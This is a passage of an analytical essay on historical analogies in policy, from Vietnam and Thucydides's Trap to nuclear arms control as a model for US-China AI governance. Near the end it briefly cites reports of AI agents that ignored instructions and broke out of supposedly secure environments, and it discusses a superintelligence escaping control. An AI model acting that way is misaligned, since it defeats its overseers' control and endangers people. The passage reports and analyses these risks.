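Neustadt and May objected to the dates. Bundy had compared the United States near the beginning of its war to France at the end of its own. He could have looked at France in 1950 or 1951, before its heaviest losses, or asked whether America in 1968 might come to resemble France in 1954. He did not need hindsight to ask this, since Vice-President Hubert Humphrey had warned Johnson in February 1965 that political opposition would steadily mount if the war escalated. By 1968 opposition had mounted, and Johnson did not run again.

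Some of the memorandum's evidence fit poorly with its conclusion. Bundy counted 320,000 American and South Vietnamese troops against at most 194,000 Viet Cong, but he left North Vietnam's regular army, more than 300,000 strong, "in the background". Including it would have made the communist side larger. He described frequent changes of government in Saigon both under the French and in 1965. He also cited a Gallup poll in which 26 per cent of Americans wanted to stop military action, 20 per cent wanted to continue the present course and 21 per cent wanted to increase it.

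Some likenesses and differences matter far more than others, so counting them would not have solved the problem. Carroll and Sørensen, two business school professors, explain why in *Strategy Theory Using Analogy* (2024), using an example from the psychologist Dedre Gentner. Three is to six as two is to four because the second number in each pair is double the first, and it doesn't matter how many other features three and two share. In an analogy about policy, the relation that matters is usually causal. Carroll and Sørensen therefore advise spelling out the argument an analogy implies, including the conditions that must be true for its conclusion to follow.

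For Vietnam, one such argument was that France lost because its opponents could endure the war longer than French voters would. If so, it mattered little that France was a colonial power and the United States was not, unless that difference made the Vietnamese less willing to fight or the Americans more willing to persist. American public support did matter, but Bundy needed to ask how long it would last.

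### Using many cases

Alexander George raised a different objection to *Thinking in Time*. He pointed out that Neustadt and May warned officials not to rely on a single analogy but did not explain how to draw correct lessons from many cases of the same kind. Researchers have tried at least two ways of drawing such lessons.

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people had made in eight conflicts, ranging from a nurses' pay dispute to a quarrel between states over water. Some experts used their unaided judgement. Others listed analogous cases, rated how similar each was to the conflict, and matched each case's outcome to one of the conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator then derived a forecast from these answers, so the experts could not adjust the result to suit a hunch.

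The unaided experts were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance, while those using structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 60 per cent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Those experts may have known more about such conflicts, so the method may not explain all of their success. Experts who worked together were no more accurate than those who worked alone.

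Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in related research on unaided experts. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that their high-confidence forecasts were right 28 per cent of the time and their low-confidence forecasts 41 per cent. It also reports that, in an earlier study, role-playing the conflict cut forecasting errors by 47 per cent. The rise from 32 to 46 per cent accuracy among Green and Armstrong's experts amounts to only about a fifth fewer errors. A later test by Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), on special events such as conflicts and epidemics, found that structured analogies improved accuracy by an average of 8.4 per cent over unaided judgement. The gain was larger when forecasters had more expertise and used more, and more relevant, analogies.

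Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, instead tried to collect every case in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. The project he led is named after Thucydides, the ancient Greek historian, who wrote that the rise of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta had made war between them inevitable. The *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, lists 16 such cases since the late fifteenth century, 12 of which ended in war.

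A fixed rule for choosing cases makes it harder to pick only the convenient ones, but someone still has to decide which cases satisfy the rule. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* says that the project followed leading historians' judgements about which powers were rising and ruling, and concedes that there is no agreed measure of national power. It also says that the usual worries about selection do not arise because the project sought "the entire universe of cases", yet it describes a continuing search for additional cases. Historians are also likely to give more attention to rivalries that end in war than to those that fade away.

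Richard Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, criticises Allison's count for unclear definitions, selection bias and leaving out other causes of war. He points out that China's economy has grown relative to those of Japan and Russia without a war. Adding those two contests would lower the share ending in war from 75 to 67 per cent. Allison has accepted that his data set is too small to support claims about laws or regularities, but he wrote in *The Atlantic* that, "judging by the historical record, war is more likely than not" between the United States and China.

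Sixteen cases are too few for a precise estimate of the rate of war. Even if they were independent draws from a single population, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 48 to 93 per cent. They are not independent, because two of the contests were partly the same struggle. After the Habsburg emperor Charles V defeated Francis I of France, Francis sought an alliance with the Ottoman sultan. The only two contests that began after 1945 both ended without war, perhaps because of nuclear weapons.

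The case file is more useful as a source of analogies to test than as a basis for estimating the odds of war. For instance, Portugal and Spain avoided war in 1494 partly because both crowns feared excommunication by the pope. Anyone listing the differences between that case and the present would notice that Washington and Beijing answer to no such authority.

### Does vetting improve decisions?

There is little direct evidence that such tests work. Neustadt and May relied on case studies in which they already knew the outcome, including successes such as Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy did examine the history of the issue and question his assumptions before delaying an air strike, but that was more than 20 years before their book appeared. Later applications also rely on hindsight. War on the Rocks suggests that a list of likenesses and differences might have shown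 in 2009 why tactics that had worked in Iraq could fail in Afghanistan. This is a counterfactual, and it is no easier to prove than the claim that firmness would have stopped Hitler.

The forecasting experiments are better evidence, but they tested how well people predicted decisions rather than whether they made good ones. No experiment seems to have compared officials who used Neustadt and May's procedure with officials who did not. An inexpensive first step would be to repeat Gilovich's study, in which trivial reminders of the Second World War made students favour more forceful intervention. If half the students filled in the procedure's lists before answering, researchers could see whether the reminders still affected them.

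Allison and the historian Niall Ferguson founded the Applied History Project at the Belfer Center in 2016 to revive this kind of work, and the centre's *Applied History Project* acknowledges its debt to Neustadt and May. In *Applied History* (May 2026), the centre's director wrote that the aim was "not to turn history into prediction" but to make historical reasoning more rigorous and useful to leaders. Applied history should check snap judgements that a situation is unprecedented, or just like some obvious past case. But the same page repeats Allison's count and reports that Xi Jinping thinks the United States and China can "beat these odds", which treats the count as a prediction.

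In an essay highlighted by a July newsletter from the Belfer Center (2026), the historian Philip Zelikow asks what Americans can learn from past successes as well as failures. Studying both would help correct the habit of studying only disasters. But a researcher who starts from successes also knows the outcome in advance, and may credit the decision-makers' reasoning for results that owed more to luck.

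## How are historical analogies used in arguments about an AI race and AI governance?

American and Chinese companies are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and politicians often describe this as an AI race that one country has to win. In July 2026, President Trump said, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period" (quoted in Greminger, 2026, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*). People who argue about this race and how governments should control AI often reason from the history of nuclear weapons.

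In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language work and followed up the reference lists. She included only works that were mainly about AI risks or governance, engaged with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. These criteria suited a survey of lessons, but they tended to exclude writers who had looked at nuclear history and found nothing in it to recommend, so the number of works is weak evidence of how good the comparison is.

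Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. Some study the early years of a powerful technology. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme, and infers that secrecy would not keep rival AI teams far behind. Others study strategy between states. One proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Each power would avoid seeking AI dominance because its rivals could sabotage the attempt. The third area is international institutions, such as an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The fourth is domestic safety rules, under which a developer might have to prove that its system's risks fall below a set limit.

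Critics object that AI is too unlike nuclear weapons for the comparison to help, because AI is software with many civilian uses and private companies build it. Hatz replies that an analogy can supply concepts, warnings and policy ideas even when the two cases are not closely alike. This is most convincing for policy ideas. In 1946 an American government committee proposed giving an international body a monopoly over dangerous nuclear work, and people who want equally drastic controls on AI can cite the proposal to show that serious people once considered such measures.

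A historical case must resemble the present more closely than Hatz acknowledges if it is to serve as a warning. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal that grew out of the committee's report, and one of the reviewed works concludes that Moscow saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The rejection is a warning about AI only if China would object for a similar reason. Concepts also carry assumptions. "Deterrence", for example, suggests that each side can see what the other is building and tell who attacked it. Khong's work on Vietnam showed that the way officials first define a problem can shape much of their decision.

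In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) want AI researchers to work on arms control, meaning agreements between rivals to limit weapons or other dangerous capabilities, usually with ways to check compliance. They rely on nuclear history because the stakes are comparable, it has the longest record of rivals building verifiable agreements, and AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence. They acknowledge choosing the nuclear comparison for clarity, and say that adding other cases, such as chemical weapons treaties, would "fragment our argument".

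A short paper has to leave some cases out, but familiarity is a poor reason to prefer a past case, as May and Jervis warned. The omitted cases might have changed the argument. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme in breach of it. An AI data centre is more like a laboratory that can make vaccines or weapons than like a missile silo. Fujimoto and Benz do list important differences between AI and nuclear weapons, and they concede that the time for AI arms control may not have come.

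### Opposite advice from history

Harvey (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO* that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has likened selling American AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In September 2026 he called for the industry to slow down, while still asking Washington to keep advanced chips from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the Chinese reaction. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts instead cite the Cold War in favour of a deal like nuclear arms control, with mutual limits and verification.

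The historian Niall Ferguson, who helped found the Applied History Project at Harvard, argues at length for such a bargain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) compares the present to the years from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, an analogy he calls "admittedly imperfect". He cites Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software and that China could not yet match when he wrote in June. He thinks Xi Jinping might reasonably fear an American cyberattack and move first, perhaps by taking control of shipping to Taiwan, which makes most of the world's best chips. He proposes détente (the Cold War term for a managed easing of tension) based on AI arms control.

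Six weeks later, the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, published the opposite advice. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that Beijing wants a treaty because it is behind and "intends to cheat". They say American courts and agencies would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They see the same dynamic in Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear treaties. They want Washington to deny China chips and chipmaking tools, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible.

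A third use of history is to question whether there is a race at all. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Belfield and Ruhl, 2022, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) describes two cases in which the United States rushed to build weapons ahead of rivals who were not rushing. Many scientists joined the effort to build the atomic bomb because they feared a German one, but Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but a 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, compared with about 40 for the United States.

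Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were right, given what they knew, to press for a bomb in 1942. They advise finding out what the rival is doing and continuing to check. The Manhattan Project shows how hard it can be to act on such findings. By late 1944 the Allies had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, yet Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project for that reason. But two mistaken races do not show that fears of a race are usually mistaken. American intelligence also underestimated a rival when it expected the first Soviet atomic test years later than it came.

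### Munich's nearest relative

Direct appeals to Munich seem rare in the 2026 debate about slowing AI development, and none seems to have had much influence on it, although an opponent of a slowdown could easily call it appeasement. The title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, comes close to that charge, but his argument is about commercial and technical advantage. Perhaps "appeasement" fits badly, since a mutual slowdown would require both sides to give something up.

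The Versailles argument is the most similar to the Munich analogy. It draws on the same period, since Hitler's march into the Rhineland breached the treaty. It also shares two of the claims in the lesson of Munich, that the rival's hostile aims are settled and that leniency encourages him. Neither Ferguson nor Dodge and Hochberg vet their analogies in the way Neustadt and May recommended. The notes below show what such a vetting might look like. The judgements in them, and in the discussion that follows, are not theirs.

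| Step | Ferguson: the atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | Dodge and Hochberg: Germany under Versailles |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Negotiate AI arms control now | Refuse it, deny China chips and go faster |
| Known | American companies have the most capable models; China is trying to catch up | Germany broke the treaty, and the victors knew |
| Unclear | How long the lead will last and what military use it has | Whether inspectors could find a secret AI project large enough to matter |
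| Presumed | China is frightened enough to bargain while behind | China will cheat whatever the terms |
| Likenesses | One power leads in a technology with military uses, and its rival feels insecure | A power dissatisfied with the existing order; limits that depend on enforcement |
| Differences | The Soviet Union had no bomb, while China has advanced AI | The victors imposed Versailles on a beaten country; a new deal would bind both sides |
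| What would change the conclusion? | China refuses any deal that leaves it behind | Inspectors reliably detect violations in a trial, and governments agree on penalties |

Ferguson's historical example fits his fears better than his remedy. Stalin did not attack the United States during its nuclear monopoly, which Ferguson attributes partly to American self-restraint. But in 1948 Stalin blockaded the western sectors of Berlin, a coercive move short of war, similar to the one Ferguson fears over Taiwan.

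Stalin did not accept limits on atomic weapons either, and he built a bomb. Ferguson acknowledges that the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up, then says that China needs to discuss them now "precisely because it is behind". But China may refuse even if it needs to. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. If he is right, an offer of détente would need either some route to equality for China or considerable pressure.

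The word "monopoly" is also doubtful. Ferguson later refers to the American and Chinese "duopoly on advanced AI", and Leavy says that China already leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A lead of some months is a much weaker basis for predicting Chinese behaviour than sole possession of a weapon.

In the Versailles case, Dodge and Hochberg say that the other powers knew about Germany's violations and lacked the will to punish them. That is a good reason to agree on penalties before signing a treaty, but it doesn't show that violations of an AI treaty would go undetected. The case also doesn't support their contrast between law-abiding democracies and cheating dictatorships, because Germany was a parliamentary democracy in the 1920s, when its army was already secretly training pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. Resentment of one-sided terms explains that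 cheating better than the type of government does.

Soviet conduct is the stronger of their two precedents, because those treaties were bargains between rivals of roughly equal power. Dodge and Hochberg call Moscow's record of compliance extremely poor, but some checks worked. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off.

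### Can anyone verify an AI agreement?

No instrument can check an AI model the way the neutron detector checked those missiles. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could see. They conclude that verification is impossible.

Many proposals therefore focus on the chips, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of them and few companies can make the best ones. Hatz cites a study of nuclear verification by Mauricio Baker, who thinks the difficulties of verifying an AI agreement could fall to levels that nuclear inspectors have handled successfully, if governments concentrate on hardware and prepare the methods in advance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a halt to dangerous AI development, led by the United States and China. Because the two countries do not trust each other,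 the proposal relies on verification rather than on China's good faith.

Chips are still harder to police than uranium. They give off no radiation, and anyone who steals a trained model's file can copy it. Dodge and Hochberg add evidence of smuggling, including a Singapore case in which prosecutors charged three men with misstating where servers were going. But this evidence also counts against their own policy, since denying chips to China requires someone to know where the chips are. Neither a blockade nor a treaty will work well if Washington cannot track chips, and if it can track them well enough for a blockade, it should be able to use some of the same methods for a treaty.

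### Companies and the pace of change

Governments built the first atomic bombs and the German army, so analogies to either leave out the private companies that lead in AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes leaders who think a slowdown may be necessary but can't risk slowing down alone. The Internet Governance Project (2026) objects that a moratorium would need every government and every computer company to comply.

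In a second analogy, Ferguson likens the AI companies to the Mafia families in *The Godfather*. He thinks a government regulator would be as powerless against them as the FBI was against the Mafia in the 1950s and 1960s. But by late July, according to Fortune, the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing advanced models, and Anthropic had suspended two of its own for several weeks to comply with export controls. Washington can evidently stop a company when it wants to, so the companies' freedom in the spring had more to do with government policy than with government weakness.

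The speed of AI development is a particular problem for treaty-makers. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* notes that a new capability generally took about a decade to reach the battlefield during the Cold War, whereas new AI capabilities arrive every few months. A list of banned capabilities that took three years to negotiate might be obsolete by the time it was finished. Limits on computing power would last longer, but they would need regular revision because better methods let developers get more from the same chips.

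### What does China want?

Dodge and Hochberg consider China's intentions clear, citing its record on trade agreements, its military build-up and its plans to invade Taiwan. These are reasons for suspicion, but they do not show what China wants from AI. The podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026) describes China as more interested in practical uses and wide adoption than in racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. Priorities can change quickly, though, and a programme for practical uses also builds up chips and skills that could serve a more ambitious one. As with the supposed missile gap, good intelligence-gathering would help more than another historical precedent.

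Dodge and Hochberg also say that China will join an agreement only if it expects a comparative advantage. But self-interest can also lead a state to accept limits that give it no advantage over its rival, if they protect it from something worse.

### A danger to whoever builds it

Some researchers fear that people could lose control of a very capable AI system, whichever country built it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says that if the United States failed to control a superintelligence, it could disempower both the United States and China. The campaigner Andrea Miotti bases his case for a ban on this shared danger, arguing in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

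A German tank in 1936 was no danger to Germany unless Germany used it badly, and an atomic bomb could explode by accident but could not pursue a goal. Dodge and Hochberg notice that AI differs from these weapons. In a section of their paper that they say an Anthropic model largely wrote, they say that AI systems are developing "a mind of their own" and that controlling the spread of such systems is incredibly important. They still recommend going as quickly as possible.

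If two powers have agreed not to build superintelligence and one considers building it in secret, its decision should depend on the risk that the system escapes control. Success would bring a gain *V*, but with probability *p* the system escapes and causes a loss *L*. Cheating has a positive expected value only if (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *pL*, which means that *p* must be less than *V*/(*V* + *L*). If the loss would be nine times as large as the gain, a government that put the risk above 10 per cent would expect to lose by cheating.

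Much then depends on how large leaders believe the risk is. If Beijing thought it was 1 per cent, Dodge and Hochberg would be right to expect cheating. The calculation also holds only if the other side is keeping the agreement. A government that expects its rival to build the system anyway will face the danger whatever it does, and may prefer to build it first. Even two frightened governments would therefore need a way to check each other's compliance.

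Hyams (2026), who sits on the board of a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, thinks there is already reason for alarm. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* cites reports of AI agents that ignored instructions and broke out of supposedly secure environments. Such incidents might persuade both governments that the risk is real, but they could also persuade each that the other's carelessness is the main problem.

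### Where the talks stand

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Before they met again in September, Campbell (2026, *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*) judged a sweeping agreement unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the worst risks. After that meeting, Prescott (2026, *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*) complained that the two governments and the industry had chosen ceremony over action. In November, at Shenzhen, the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*) reports that neither side has explained how this will work.

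The Shenzhen agreement is weak evidence for either analogy. It does not require China to accept second place, so it cannot test Ferguson's presumption that Beijing will negotiate while it is behind. Nor can it show whether China would cheat under inspection, because it provides no known means of inspection. A small trial would be more informative. Each government could let the other's inspectors count the chips in a few declared data centres, after planting a discrepancy to see whether the inspectors detect it.
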